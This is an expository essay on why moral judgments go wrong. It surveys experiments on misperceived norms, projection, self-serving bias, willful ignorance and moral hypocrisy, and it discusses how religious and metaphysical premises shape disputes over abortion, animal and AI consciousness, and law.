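Misjudging what others think can lead people to act against their own moral judgment. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, and brought them together in groups of 30 from the same area. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. But about three quarters of the men underestimated how many others in their group agreed, even though they earned money for accurate guesses.

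The researchers told half of the men the true number. Every man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men told the true number, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the others. Three to five months later, about 16% of the informed men reported that their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the others. About 6% reported that their wives had interviewed for one, compared with 1% of the others. Slightly more of the informed men's wives had found such jobs, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

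In a second experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a choice between phoning people from home and interviewing them in shopping malls for 20% more pay. Some of the women first learned that 82% of young married Saudi men supported women working outside the home. This raised the share who chose the malls from 18% to 33%.

Here a factual correction changed conduct, which corrections failed to do in many of the experiments on policy attitudes. Most of the men already thought women should be free to work, so they had to give up only their fear of what the neighbours would say, not a moral view. The researchers did not ask the men what their wives wanted, and a man who learns what his neighbours think may still be mistaken about his wife's wishes.

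The misunderstanding may also be narrower than it sounds. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students in Riyadh, largely confirmed that people underestimate support for women working, but found a markedly different pattern in answers about how a mother's job affects her family. So a man may know that his neighbours would allow women to work but still misjudge what they think of mothers who do.

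Americans make similar mistakes about one another. Bursztyn and his co-authors note that in 1968 most white Americans greatly overestimated how many other white people supported racial segregation. For *The Perception Gap* (2019), More in Common, an organisation that studies political division, surveyed about 2,100 Americans. Democrats and Republicans each thought that about 55% of the other side held extreme views, when the true figure was about 30%.

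Correcting such beliefs seems to help only a little. In 2024 Jan Voelkel and colleagues published a test of 25 short online treatments on more than 32,000 Americans. Telling people what their opponents really thought was among the best ways to reduce support for undemocratic practices, such as ignoring court rulings that favour the other party. But even the best treatments reduced that support by only a few points on a 100-point scale. We also shouldn't expect this kind of correction to settle the disputes that first divided the parties, because a Democrat who learns that few Republicans want to break the rules has less reason to break them first but no new reason to change her mind about abortion or taxes.

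### Imagining and asking

People often guess what others feel by starting from what they feel themselves, which psychologists call *projection*. This sometimes works. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, cite a study in which married people would have predicted their spouses' preferences more accurately if they had simply assumed their spouses agreed with them. Projection works badly when the two people differ, including when one must decide for the other. The surrogates in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* believed they should follow their partners' wishes, but could not entirely set aside their own.

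Projection also goes wrong when one person is comfortable and the other is in pain. The economist George Loewenstein calls this an *empathy gap*. In 2011 he, Loran Nordgren and Mary-Hunter McDonnell asked people whether it was acceptable to interrogate prisoners by keeping them in the cold. People who had an arm in ice water while they answered thought the treatment more painful and less acceptable than comfortable people did. Those who had taken their arm out ten minutes earlier judged it much as the comfortable group did. So even someone who has recently felt a pain may underestimate it when deciding whether to inflict it on others.

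Stereotypes, such as the belief that hardship makes people feel less pain, also cause errors. But some stereotypes are partly accurate, so discarding them doesn't guarantee a correct judgment. Eyal and colleagues point out that a young person who ignores everything she believes about old age may understand an old man less well.

This helps explain why a popular remedy, putting yourself in the other person's shoes, fails. Across 25 experiments by Eyal and colleagues, on tasks such as reading emotions in faces, detecting lies and predicting a partner's tastes, telling participants to do this slightly reduced their accuracy. They relied somewhat less on their own point of view, but what they imagined instead was no better. When the researchers described several of the experiments to 336 people, 68% predicted that the instruction would improve accuracy.

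The last experiment compared imagining with asking. In each of 104 couples, one partner predicted how the other would rate 20 statements of opinion on a seven-point scale. Some used any method they liked, some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it, and others spent those five minutes asking their partner about the statements. The table shows the average number of exact predictions.

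| | Correct out of 20 | How many they thought were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Any method | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

People who asked others what they thought judged their views much more accurately than people who only imagined them, but were hardly more confident. Those who asked about only half of the statements improved only on that half. The researchers had chosen statements for which knowing one answer helps little in predicting another. This could explain why families who have talked about dying don't reliably predict each other's choices. A woman may have told her son that she doesn't want to suffer without ever telling him whether she would accept a feeding tube.

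These were mostly low-stakes questions, and the partners had no reason to lie. Imagining an opponent's point of view may do more harm. Epley warns in *Be Mindwise* that it can drive two sides further apart, and Eyal and colleagues cite competitive negotiations in which people who tried it overestimated how selfish the other side would be. Asking has limits too. Slaves had reason to hide their feelings from their owners, and newborns can't answer. People also disagree about whether some animals and machines feel or want anything.

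### When the feelings are known

People who agree about what someone feels and wants may still disagree about what to do for them. In interviews reported in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 26 people who had made medical decisions for someone else discussed computer programs that would predict the patient's wishes. Five said they wouldn't use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests, not on what the patient would have chosen. Even a perfect prediction would not have changed how they decided. Such people may be quite common, since *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates gave more weight to the patient's well-being than to their preferences.

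What counts as well-being is open to dispute. *Well-Being After Severe Brain Injury* distinguishes it from health, and notes that a person who loses the use of her legs is less healthy but not necessarily worse off. If she says a year later that she is as happy as before, two doctors may both believe her but disagree about whether this is a good recovery.

The choice between the public's ratings and patients' ratings can affect how a health service spends its money. Many services compare treatments in *quality-adjusted life years*, which count a year in full health as 1 and a year in poorer health as a fraction. Suppose the public rates a year with paralysed legs at 0.6, while people who are paralysed rate it at 0.9. By the public's rating, saving a paralysed person's life for ten years is worth 6 quality-adjusted life years, and curing the paralysis for ten years is worth 4. By the patients'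 rating, saving the life is worth 9 and the cure is worth 1.

A health service that uses the patients' ratings therefore has more reason to keep paralysed people alive and less reason to pay for research that would let them walk. Some people will accept both results, but others will say that being able to walk matters even for someone who is happy without it. No survey of how paralysed people feel can show that this view is wrong.

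## How much moral error comes from self-interest and partiality?

People who know the facts and hold reasonable values may still reach whatever verdict suits them. Suppose a landlord is deciding whether to keep a tenant's deposit because of a scratch on the floor. He may persuade himself that the tenant made the scratch, although his own photographs show it was there before she moved in. He may accept that it came from ordinary use but decide that scratches don't count as "ordinary wear", a definition he would have rejected when he was a tenant. Or he may know that he owes her the money and keep it anyway.

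His interest distorts a factual belief when he ignores the photographs, and his application of a principle when he redefines wear. Either way, he reaches a mistaken moral verdict. If he keeps money that he knows he owes, he acts badly, but his verdict is correct.

Nobody has worked out what share of moral error comes from self-interest. Any such share would overlap with the shares from other causes. The landlord's false belief about the scratch, for example, is both a factual mistake and a result of his self-interest. Experimenters have instead given people the same facts and varied who stands to gain.

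### Two readings of one case file

In the 1990s the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, with several colleagues, gave pairs of students the same 27 pages of evidence about a collision between a motorcycle and a car. One student played the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the defendant. If they couldn't agree on a settlement, they had to accept the award of a judge who had read the same file. Before bargaining, each student guessed the judge's award, with a reward for accuracy, and said what settlement would be fair.

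In an experiment published in 1993, plaintiffs put the fair settlement about $17,700 higher, on average, than defendants did. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that plaintiffs' guesses about the award were also almost twice as high as defendants' in this line of research. In that paper's own experiment, the 39 pairs who settled had started with guesses $6,562 apart, on average, and the 10 who failed to settle had started $41,800 apart. The students lost money by holding out, because each paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes of bargaining.

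People also favour whichever principle of fairness pays them more. In a 1979 experiment by David Messick and Keith Sentis, one person had worked seven hours for $25 and another had worked ten. On average, participants in the role of the ten-hour worker thought they deserved $35.24, while those in the role of the seven-hour worker thought the other person deserved $30.29. Equal pay per hour would give the ten-hour worker $35.71, and equal pay for the job would give $25. Everyone knew the hours, so the gap didn't come from a factual mistake. Both principles are defensible, but someone who would switch between them if the roles were reversed isn't really following either.

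Experience doesn't seem to eliminate self-serving bias in judgments of fairness. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, report it in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Stark and Milyavsky, in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, write that lawyers, like law students, tend to make self-serving judgments of fairness when they represent a client.

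### Choosing not to find out

People can also protect a convenient choice by not learning whom it hurts. In 2007 Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang had students choose between two options, A and B, that each paid the student and a stranger. The student always earned a dollar more from A. A random draw decided what the stranger would get.

| | If their interests conflict | If their interests agree |
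|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 for the student, $1 for the stranger | $6 for the student, $5 for the stranger |
| Option B | $5 for the student, $5 for the stranger | $5 for the student, $1 for the stranger |

When students knew that their interests conflicted with the stranger's, only 26% chose A. Other students didn't know whether their interests conflicted but could find out for free by clicking a button. Among those whose interests did conflict, 63% chose A (Larson and Capra, 2009, *Exploiting moral wiggle room*).

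A student who hasn't looked can defend choosing A. As far as she knows, the stranger is equally likely to get $1 or $5 from either option, so A earns her an extra dollar and costs him nothing on average. Her decision not to look is harder to defend. If she is willing to give up a dollar so that the stranger gets four more, looking will cost her 50 cents on average and bring him an extra $2.

The result has held up well. Larson and Capra repeated the experiment with paper folders, so that staying ignorant took as much effort as finding out, and got similar results from a small sample. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined experiments with 6,531 participants in total and found that 40% avoided the information, and that the chance to avoid it reduced altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points. But the size of the effect varies. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*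 (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that the share who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73% across 14 studies, and also cites some studies that found no effect.

Some people stay ignorant for reasons other than wanting an excuse. In *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, Exley and Kessler (2021) had some people choose between payments to two strangers, with nothing to gain themselves. Many still didn't look at the available information. From four studies with 4,626 participants, Exley and Kessler estimate that at most 19% to 34% of the ignorance in the original set-up comes from people wanting to protect their image, including their self-image. The rest may come from laziness, inattention or confusion.

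But some people do value ignorance. Serra Garcia and Szech (2019) found that participants would, on average, pay to keep an envelope of morally relevant information closed. Vu and Molho report in *Reluctant altruism* that people who choose to look at such information give more than people who receive it automatically. This suggests that those who would give only under pressure are more likely to avoid looking.

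### The meat paradox

Many people who care about animals also eat them, which psychologists call the *meat paradox*. One way to reduce the discomfort is to suppose that the animals have less of a mind. Brock Bastian, Steve Loughnan and colleagues published three studies of this in 2012. They found that people credited animals they considered suitable to eat with fewer mental capacities. That could mean only that people prefer to eat simpler animals, so the researchers also varied whether people had a stake in the answer. In one study of 128 people, those who expected to eat beef or lamb shortly afterwards credited the animal with less of a mind than those who expected to eat fruit.

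Self-interest can also affect how much moral weight people give to a belief they accept. In 2016, Piazza and Loughnan found that telling people a kind of animal was highly intelligent raised the moral standing they gave to tapirs and to an invented species, but not to pigs. Most participants came from cultures that eat pork and had never been offered tapir. They seem to have treated intelligence as morally important only when it didn't threaten their diet.

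These experiments are evidence that meat-eaters judge food animals differently, but they are weaker evidence that wanting to eat meat causes every such difference. People also learn from childhood which animals count as food. A 2025 study tested whether eating meat makes people avoid information about its harms, and Grossman and Hua describe its results as mixed and sensitive to details of the design.

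### Wanting to appear fair

People sometimes judge correctly but don't act on their judgment. For the first study of *In a Very Different Voice* (1997), the American psychologist Daniel Batson asked participants to divide two tasks between themselves and a stranger who would never know how they had decided. One task was easy and offered a chance to win $30, and the other was dull and offered nothing. Of the 20 participants, 16 took the better task, but only one of the 16 said afterwards that this was moral.

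Batson then suggested tossing a coin. Ten of 20 people tossed one, and nine of the ten got the better task. With a fair coin, nine or more would get it only about 1% of the time, so some must have ignored the result. Batson called this *moral hypocrisy*, the wish to appear moral while avoiding the sacrifices that being moral requires.

Larger experiments have found the same pattern. In three studies, Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange (2019), in *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy*, asked 1,151 people to divide a short task and a long one. Among those who chose to leave the decision to chance, 68%, 88% and 69% took the short task. If half of them lost the draw, about 37%, 76% and 39% of the losers took the short task anyway.

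This kind of hypocrisy can also distort judgment. In a later version of the experiment, Batson's team secretly watched the coin tosses. People who cheated rated the morality of their choice at 5.56 on a nine-point scale, while those who took the better task without a toss rated theirs at 3.89 (Sie 2015, *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons*). The cheaters judged their choice more favorably even though they had been just as selfish and less honest.

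Sie doubts that taking the better task is wrong. If you knelt to help someone pick up her shopping and found a bracelet on the pavement before another helper arrived, it would be kind to toss a coin for it, but hardly anyone thinks you must. If Sie is right, Batson's participants may have called their choice less than moral because he had asked them about morality, not because they had broken a principle they accept. Her objection works for participants who openly took the better task, but it is much less convincing for those who tossed a coin and ignored the result.

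### Do people's interests predict their politics?

From the late 1970s onwards, the American political scientist David Sears and his colleagues found that people's circumstances often don't predict their policy views well. This suggests that self-interest distorts moral judgment less in politics than in these experiments. White parents whose children might have to travel to a racially mixed school, for example, were hardly more opposed to school busing than other white people. Party, ideology and racial attitudes predicted policy views much better. Circumstances predicted views well mainly when the stakes were large and obvious, as with homeowners' support for cutting property tax.

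Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban replied in *The Hidden Agenda of the Political Mind* (2014) that this research defined self-interest too narrowly. It dealt mostly with immediate material gains, and researchers often adjusted for people's party and ideology before comparing them. If poor people become Democrats because Democrats favour welfare, then comparing poor Democrats only with rich Democrats removes much of the effect of poverty that the researchers set out to measure.

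Weeden and Kurzban also counted interests in social standing and family life. They argued that people who marry early and have many children benefit from rules that discourage casual sex, because such rules make marriages more secure. In their view, this helps explain why such people oppose abortion. They also pointed to strong links between people's race, religion or sexual orientation and their views on issues that directly affect those groups.

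Adjusting for party can hide the effect of interests, but a broad definition of self-interest makes it hard to tell interest from other influences. A gay man may support a law against discrimination because he benefits from it, or because he knows better than most people what discrimination is like. Religious couples with large families may also have learned their views on abortion from their church.

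Even a perfect correlation between interests and views wouldn't show who was mistaken. Slaveholders had an interest in slavery and slaves had an interest in abolition, but only the slaveholders were wrong. Someone who discounts every opinion that benefits its holder will often discount the opinions of the people who know most about an injustice.

### Family, friends and nation

Whether favouring one's own family is a moral error depends on one's values. In 1793 the English philosopher William Godwin imagined a fire from which one could save either Archbishop Fénelon, whose books would benefit thousands, or a chambermaid. He thought one should save Fénelon even if the chambermaid was one's own mother. If everyone's interests count equally, as Godwin believed, a son who saves his mother has let affection bias him.

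Many philosophers think the son is right. Bernard Williams discussed a man who can save either his wife or a stranger. If the man first has to consider whether morality permits him to prefer his wife, Williams wrote, he has "one thought too many". On this view, people owe more to those they love, and a man who felt no inclination to favor them would be the one making a mistake. An investigator who records the son's choice as biased is therefore assuming that Godwin is right.

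The same is true of partiality toward one's own country. Suppose a minister can fund either a hospital that will save 10 citizens or vaccines that will save 200 foreigners. If all lives count equally, she should buy the vaccines. If she owes each citizen 30 times as much as each foreigner, she should choose the hospital, because saving 10 citizens counts as much as saving 300 foreigners. More facts about the vaccines won't settle which weighting is right.

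But some partiality is an error on either view. If the vaccines would save 400 people, and the minister believes the figure is 200 only because she would rather spend the money at home, she reaches the wrong verdict even by her own weighting. She would also be inconsistent if she condemned a foreign minister for favouring his citizens in the same way. And most people who think a mother should put her son first don't want her to judge his trial.

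In a 2007 study of 76 people who divided an easy task and a hard one, Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno found that people judged the same act more kindly when a member of their own group did it. Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel (2024), in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of “Moral Hypocrisy”*, repeated the study with 610 people, randomly assigned to groups with meaningless labels, and didn't reproduce the original findings. Only people who identified strongly with their group favoured it, according to APS's *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy*. When the researchers grouped another 606 people by political party, participants judged the other party's members as less fair. This difference is hard to justify as loyalty, because dividing up puzzles has nothing to do with politics.

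### What reduces the bias?

Keeping people unaware of their own interest can reduce bias considerably if it is done before they read the evidence. In a 1995 version of the motorcycle experiment, some students learned which side they were on before reading the file, and others only afterwards. When students knew beforehand, the two sides' guesses about the award differed by $18,555 and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned afterwards, the guesses differed by $6,936 and 6% failed to settle. Both groups had the same stake when they made their guesses, so much of the bias must have arisen while they were reading. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment with largely similar results.

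Most people already know which side they are on. In Babcock and Loewenstein's research, telling people about the bias toward their own side had no effect, because they expected it in their opponents but not in themselves. But having them list the weaknesses in their own case reduced the average gap between the two sides' guesses from $21,783 to $4,676, and only 1 of 23 pairs failed to settle, compared with 9 of 26 pairs who made no list. Even so, the two sides could still have agreed on an unfair settlement.

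Role reversal sounds similar to having litigants list weaknesses, but it seems to achieve less. Batson (2008), in *Moral masquerades*, concludes that imagining oneself in another person's place has only limited effects on moral behaviour. As in the experiments on guessing what a partner thinks, imagining someone's position doesn't teach people anything about it, whereas listing weaknesses requires litigants to go back to the evidence.

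Fewer people also stay ignorant when ignorance is less convenient. Grossman (2014), in *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*, found that 45% of people stayed ignorant when they had to click to learn the stranger's payoff. The share fell to 25% when they had to click either way, and to 3% when they had to click to avoid learning it.

An old remedy for partiality is to let someone with no stake decide, but people who seem neutral may not be. *More Than a Feelin'* reports that psychological experts given the same facts rate a defendant as more dangerous when they believe the prosecution has hired them. People who really have no stake may also not bother to learn what they need to know. In Exley and Kessler's study, removing participants' own stake by having them choose between payments to two strangers reduced ignorance by at most about a third.

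## Can evidence settle moral disputes that rest on religious or metaphysical premises?

Two people with nothing to gain from a law on euthanasia may still disagree about it because only one of them believes in God. In *The Argument from Disagreement to Moral Skepticism*, the philosopher Christopher Love (2018) imagines two such colleagues. Jack wants to spare dying patients pain and indignity, while Jim fears that old people will feel pressured to end their lives. Research could show how often that happens. But Jack, an atheist, also thinks we owe our lives to nobody, while Jim thinks a loving creator made us for purposes that euthanasia might thwart.

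Jim's belief is a *worldview premise*, a religious or metaphysical claim that supports moral verdicts and that observation seems unable to settle. Others concern whether souls are reborn, when a person begins and ceases to exist, and which beings are conscious. These claims are about how the world is, so they are not values. But they differ from ordinary factual claims, such as claims about murder rates, because the two sides rarely agree on what would count as evidence against them.

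The boundary between metaphysical and empirical premises isn't sharp. The psychiatrist Ian Stevenson spent decades collecting reports of young children who seemed to remember a previous life. If such children often gave accurate details that they could not have learned from anyone, that would be some evidence for rebirth. Critics reply that the child's family and the dead person's family had often compared stories before anyone wrote down what the child said.

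### Three claims about abortion

A common argument against abortion has three premises:

1. A human embryo is a living human organism from conception.
2. Every living human organism is a person.
3. It is wrong to kill an innocent person.

The first premise is biological. *Balancing Abortion Rights and Fetal Rights* (Jacobs, 2019) found that 80% of its American participants thought biologists were the best qualified to say when a human's life begins. The second premise may depend on whether embryos have souls or on what "person" means. If a person is a being that can think about itself, an embryo is not a person, and a newborn may not be one either.

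In *A Defense of Abortion* (1971), the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson accepted for the sake of argument that a foetus is a person from conception. In her example, you wake up connected to a famous violinist with failing kidneys. His admirers have kidnapped you because only your blood type can save him, and he will die unless you stay connected for nine months. Thomson thought that staying would be kind but that you may leave, because the violinist's right to life does not include a right to use your body.

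Critics object that the person connected to the violinist was kidnapped, so the example fits pregnancy after rape better than other pregnancies. They also say that parents owe their children more than they owe a stranger, and that disconnecting the violinist lets him die of his disease, whereas many abortions kill the foetus directly. People who agree that the foetus is a person can disagree about these objections, so settling when personhood begins would not end the dispute.

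Don Marquis argued against abortion in 1989 without claiming that a foetus is a person. He thought that killing an adult is wrong mainly because it takes away the experiences and projects that would have made up the victim's future. He concluded that killing a foetus is seriously wrong for the same reason, since a foetus usually has a future like ours. Someone who doubts that souls exist can accept this argument.

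Marquis still needed a metaphysical premise, that the adult who would enjoy this future is the same individual as the foetus. The philosopher Jeff McMahan denies this of early foetuses. He thinks each of us is a mind, so nobody exists to lose a future until the brain can support consciousness. Even if Marquis was right about what a foetus loses, he had not answered Thomson, since the violinist has a valuable future too.

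### Do beliefs about conception track views on abortion?

Many Americans accept both that an embryo is a person and that the woman should decide whether to have an abortion. *Majority of Americans Continue To Say Abortion Should Be Legal* (Hartig, Cerda and Kallo, 2026) reports a survey of 8,512 adults. Thirty-nine percent said their views closely matched the statement that human life begins at conception, "so an embryo is a person with rights", and 52% said the same of the statement that the decision should belong solely to the pregnant woman. A third said both statements described their views at least somewhat well.

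Pew Research Center's *America's Abortion Quandary* (2022) reports answers by party to almost identical statements. The table shows the percentages who said each statement fitted their views at least somewhat well.

| | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the foetus is a person with rights | 39% | 9% |
| Only that the woman alone should decide | 19% | 55% |
| Both | 36% | 30% |

Beliefs about the foetus correspond closely to attitudes to abortion at the extremes. Of the people who wanted abortion to be illegal without exception, 73% accepted only the statement about the foetus, while 76% of those who wanted it to be legal without exception accepted only the one about the woman. But Deseret News cites Pew's finding that 33% of those who generally supported legal abortion also thought the statement about the foetus fitted their views at least somewhat.

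Some of these people may agree with Thomson. Others may have endorsed only part of the statement, which combines claims about when life begins, personhood, and rights. *Still a moral dilemma*, an interview study of 30 health professionals in Ethiopia, separated these claims. Most participants distinguished biological life from moral status. Many of these participants thought that life begins at conception, yet all of them defended abortion in at least some situations.

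People may also hold beliefs that aren't among the answer choices in such surveys. In *Perceptions and moral distress in surplus embryo disposition among Japanese IVF patients*, patients who thought of their spare embryos as "life" also said the embryos were not yet human beings. Some described an embryo as a baby "waiting in the sky". Answers to a yes-or-no question about whether life begins at conception would leave out much of what these patients believe.

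### The widow who eats fish

Beliefs about the dead can make an apparently harmless act seem harmful. *Culture and moral development* (Shweder, 2012), first published in the 1980s, compared families in Bhubaneswar, an orthodox Hindu temple town in India, with families in a university neighbourhood of Chicago. The Indian participants thought it morally wrong for a widow to eat fish, while the Americans saw the rule against it as an arbitrary custom. Shweder used such findings to argue against Turiel's definition of morality in terms of harm, injustice and rights.

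In *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) recount a reply by Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig. People in Bhubaneswar believed that fish increases a woman's sexual appetite, and that a widow who ate it would act on her desires and offend her dead husband's spirit. Americans would presumably agree that hurting one's husband is wrong. On this reading, the two groups share a value but disagree about what happens when a widow eats fish.

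Evidence could settle part of that disagreement. A researcher could test whether fish affects sexual desire, but not whether the husband's spirit is watching. Even someone who believes in the spirit may doubt that a widow's new relationship is an offence against him, or think that he has no right to control her, so Turiel and his colleagues have not shown that the whole dispute is about facts.

The reasons people gave in another case fit Shweder's interpretation better. According to *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, Brahmins also condemned a son who ate chicken shortly after his father's death. They believed this would stop the father's soul from reaching the afterlife, which is a harm, but they justified the rule by citing pollution of the soul and defilement of the body. An interviewer could find out which belief mattered by asking whether the son may eat chicken once his father's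 soul has reached the afterlife.

Not everyone in a town necessarily accepts its official beliefs. Wainryb (2005), in *Moral Development in Culture*, criticises Shweder and others for treating cultures as if their members agreed. She cites research among the Druze, a religious community in the Middle East, in which most women and girls thought it unfair for husbands and fathers to control their choices but feared divorce, eviction or violence if they disobeyed. A widow who never eats fish may likewise be following the rule because she fears her living relatives, rather than because she accepts the belief behind it.

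### Which beings are conscious?

A nurse who misjudges a patient's pain is usually right that the patient can feel something, but people dispute whether a crab or a computer can feel anything at all. Scientists can still collect relevant evidence. In 2009, Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. The crabs were more likely to abandon a shell if it was of a kind they liked less, so they were not simply fleeing by reflex. The philosopher Jonathan Birch later led a review of more than 300 studies, after which Britain included crabs, octopuses and their relatives in its 2022 law on animal sentience.

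Evidence that crabs weigh a shock against a good shell makes it harder to maintain that they are mere machines, but it doesn't prove that they feel pain. Two biologists can agree about everything the crabs do and still disagree about whether this weighing requires any feeling. The answer depends on what consciousness is, and experiments on crabs can't settle that without some assumption about which behaviour goes with experience.

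Machines are harder to assess because a language model trained on human writing can describe pain whether or not it feels any. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues proposed looking instead for features that leading scientific theories associate with consciousness, such as a central store that makes information available to the rest of the system. Engineers can check for these features, but the method assumes that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. Someone who thinks consciousness requires living tissue or a soul would reject this. In the 2020 survey of philosophers, about 39% thought some future AI systems would be conscious and 27% thought none would.

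People may not need certainty to reach a moral verdict. If a cook who thought it 5% likely that crabs feel pain comes to think it 60% likely, she has a much stronger reason to stun them before boiling them. Stunning takes little effort or money, so she can decide to do it without knowing what consciousness is. But the same change may not settle whether she should stop eating crabs.

### Love's reply to the sceptic

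Love tries to answer arguments, such as McGrath's, that disagreement undermines moral knowledge. He suggests that many moral disagreements may stem from disagreements about worldview premises. If so, anyone who knows the truth about those premises can know the moral truth too. He imagines two scientists, Claire and Iva, who are equally intelligent and well trained. Claire's worldview is correct and Iva's is not, so on Love's account Iva's dissent gives Claire no reason to give up her moral belief.

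Claire still has to know that her worldview is correct, and equally thoughtful people dispute that too. To deal with this, Love describes Mrs Brown, an honest and intelligent retired woman who has studied the great questions for ten years. She can examine her own arguments and motives, but she can't tell whether her opponents are protecting a way of life they don't want to give up. Love concludes that Mrs Brown may keep her beliefs.

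This reasoning is unconvincing, because an equally honest opponent could apply it to Mrs Brown. At least one of them would be wrong, and neither could find out which by examining her own conscience. The litigants in Babcock and Loewenstein's research also expected bias in their opponents but not in themselves.

Love assumes, but doesn't argue, that many moral disagreements stem from worldview premises. He does argue that such premises can *entail* moral conclusions, despite Hume's is-ought gap. His example is that if God loves us, wills our good and has a perfectly loving character that is the ground of goodness, we seem to have a duty to obey God. But calling God's character the ground of goodness already makes a claim about what is good, so Love hasn't derived an "ought" from facts alone.

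If Love's assumption is right, the disagreements he discusses are weaker evidence that there are no moral truths, since people can disagree about God and the soul even if moral truths exist. But if nobody can know whether the premises are true, nobody can know whether a verdict that depends on them is true. This doubt wouldn't extend to every moral belief, since Jim's fear that old people will feel pressure to die could be a good reason to oppose euthanasia even if God does not exist.

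### Testing what observation can't settle

One way to test a worldview premise is to see whether it fits a person's other beliefs. An embryo can split into twins during roughly its first two weeks. Someone who thinks each embryo receives one soul at conception has to explain where the second twin's soul comes from. A large share of embryos also die naturally, many before the woman knows she is pregnant. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that anyone who thinks every embryo is a person should regard these deaths as one of the worst disasters in the world.

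Arguments of this kind can show that someone's beliefs conflict, but not which belief to give up. A believer could say that God supplies a second soul when an embryo splits. She could also accept that embryo deaths are a disaster and call for more research into preventing them.

Historical evidence can test premises about texts and events. For centuries, popes supported their claims to political power with a document in which the emperor Constantine supposedly gave them authority over the western Roman Empire. In 1440 the scholar Lorenzo Valla showed that it was a forgery, partly by pointing out that its Latin came from a later period. In Love's example, two Christians, Mary and Emma, disagree about sex because only Mary thinks the Bible is a trustworthy record of God's purposes. Historians can help them work out when a passage was written and whether the events it describes happened, but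 not whether God inspired its author.

Other philosophers think such claims cannot be assessed. In 1936 the English philosopher A. J. Ayer argued that statements about God are meaningless because no possible observation could verify them. His view is too sweeping, since the problem of the twins' souls makes sense even to people who can't solve it. Some religious thinkers also consider evidence irrelevant, because they see faith as a commitment rather than a hypothesis.

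In practice, the parties may not agree on what would count as a test. Lyreskog and colleagues point out that some people take an unusual mental experience as a sign of a chemical imbalance, while others take it as a blessing or a curse. Each side can then dismiss the other's evidence as the wrong kind.

### Do religious beliefs shape moral views or follow them?

If people choose religious or metaphysical premises to fit their moral views, refuting a premise may do little to change those views. In 1971 the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant body in the United States, called for laws that would allow abortion in cases such as rape or damage to the mother's health. By 1980 it wanted to ban abortion except to save the mother's life. The Bible had not changed, so Baptists must have changed how they read it or how much weight they gave to other considerations.

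In 2009, Epley and colleagues had religious people give a speech for or against the death penalty. Giving the speech shifted both the speakers' own views and their estimates of God's view. This can be reasonable, since someone who believes that God is always right should change her estimate of God's opinion when a good argument changes hers. But she can't then cite that estimate as independent support for her own opinion.

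Judgments about when a person's life *ends* can also depend on moral views. *Moral Evaluations of Organ Transplantation Influence Judgments of Death and Causation* reports that people's moral views about removing organs affect whether they judge a patient to be dead. People may be adjusting their view of the facts to suit their moral verdict. Or, as the bioethicist Robert Veatch has argued, people discussing organ donation may use "dead" to mean that the patient no longer has full moral standing.

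Evidence also suggests that religion can change moral views. Pakistan used a lottery to allocate places in a government-run programme for the 2006 pilgrimage to Mecca. David Clingingsmith, Asim Khwaja and Michael Kremer compared winners with losers and found that the pilgrims became more accepting of education and employment for women. Since chance decided who went, earlier moral views can't explain the difference. But the pilgrims had also travelled abroad and met Muslims from many countries, which may have mattered more than any change in doctrine.

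People who share a religion don't necessarily share premises or moral verdicts. In Pew's 2022 survey, nearly three quarters of white evangelicals said that human life begins at conception. According to National Catholic Reporter, Black Protestants are also highly religious, but only 38% said so, and 66% wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases. *Abortion attitudes, religious and moral beliefs, and pastoral care* found that Protestant leaders in Georgia with very different views on abortion believed in the sacredness of all life.

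### Making laws without agreement

A government can't wait for citizens to agree about the soul because, as Lyreskog and colleagues observe, making no decision about a disputed practice in effect permits or forbids it. The American philosopher John Rawls proposed that citizens should justify basic laws with *public reasons*, which others could reasonably accept whatever their religion. Under this proposal, Jim could argue in public that legal euthanasia would put pressure on old people, but he couldn't rest his case only on God's purposes. Rawls later said that people may also give religious arguments, provided they offer sufficient public reasons in due course.

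Many people distinguish what is wrong from what the law should forbid. In Pew's 2022 survey, 48% of Americans said abortion is sometimes morally wrong but should still be legal, while 22% said it should be illegal whenever it is wrong. Thomson's argument suits public debate because people can discuss it without agreeing on whether a foetus is a person.

The philosopher Michael Sandel objects that setting a moral question aside can amount to answering it. In 1858 Senator Stephen Douglas wanted settlers in each American territory to decide for themselves whether to allow slavery, whatever anyone thought of its morality. Abraham Lincoln replied that this made sense only if slavery wasn't wrong. Similarly, a person who thinks abortion kills a child will not accept that the state is neutral when it leaves the choice to the mother. Public reason is also more demanding for Jim than for Jack, who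 can state nearly all his reasons in terms Rawls would allow.

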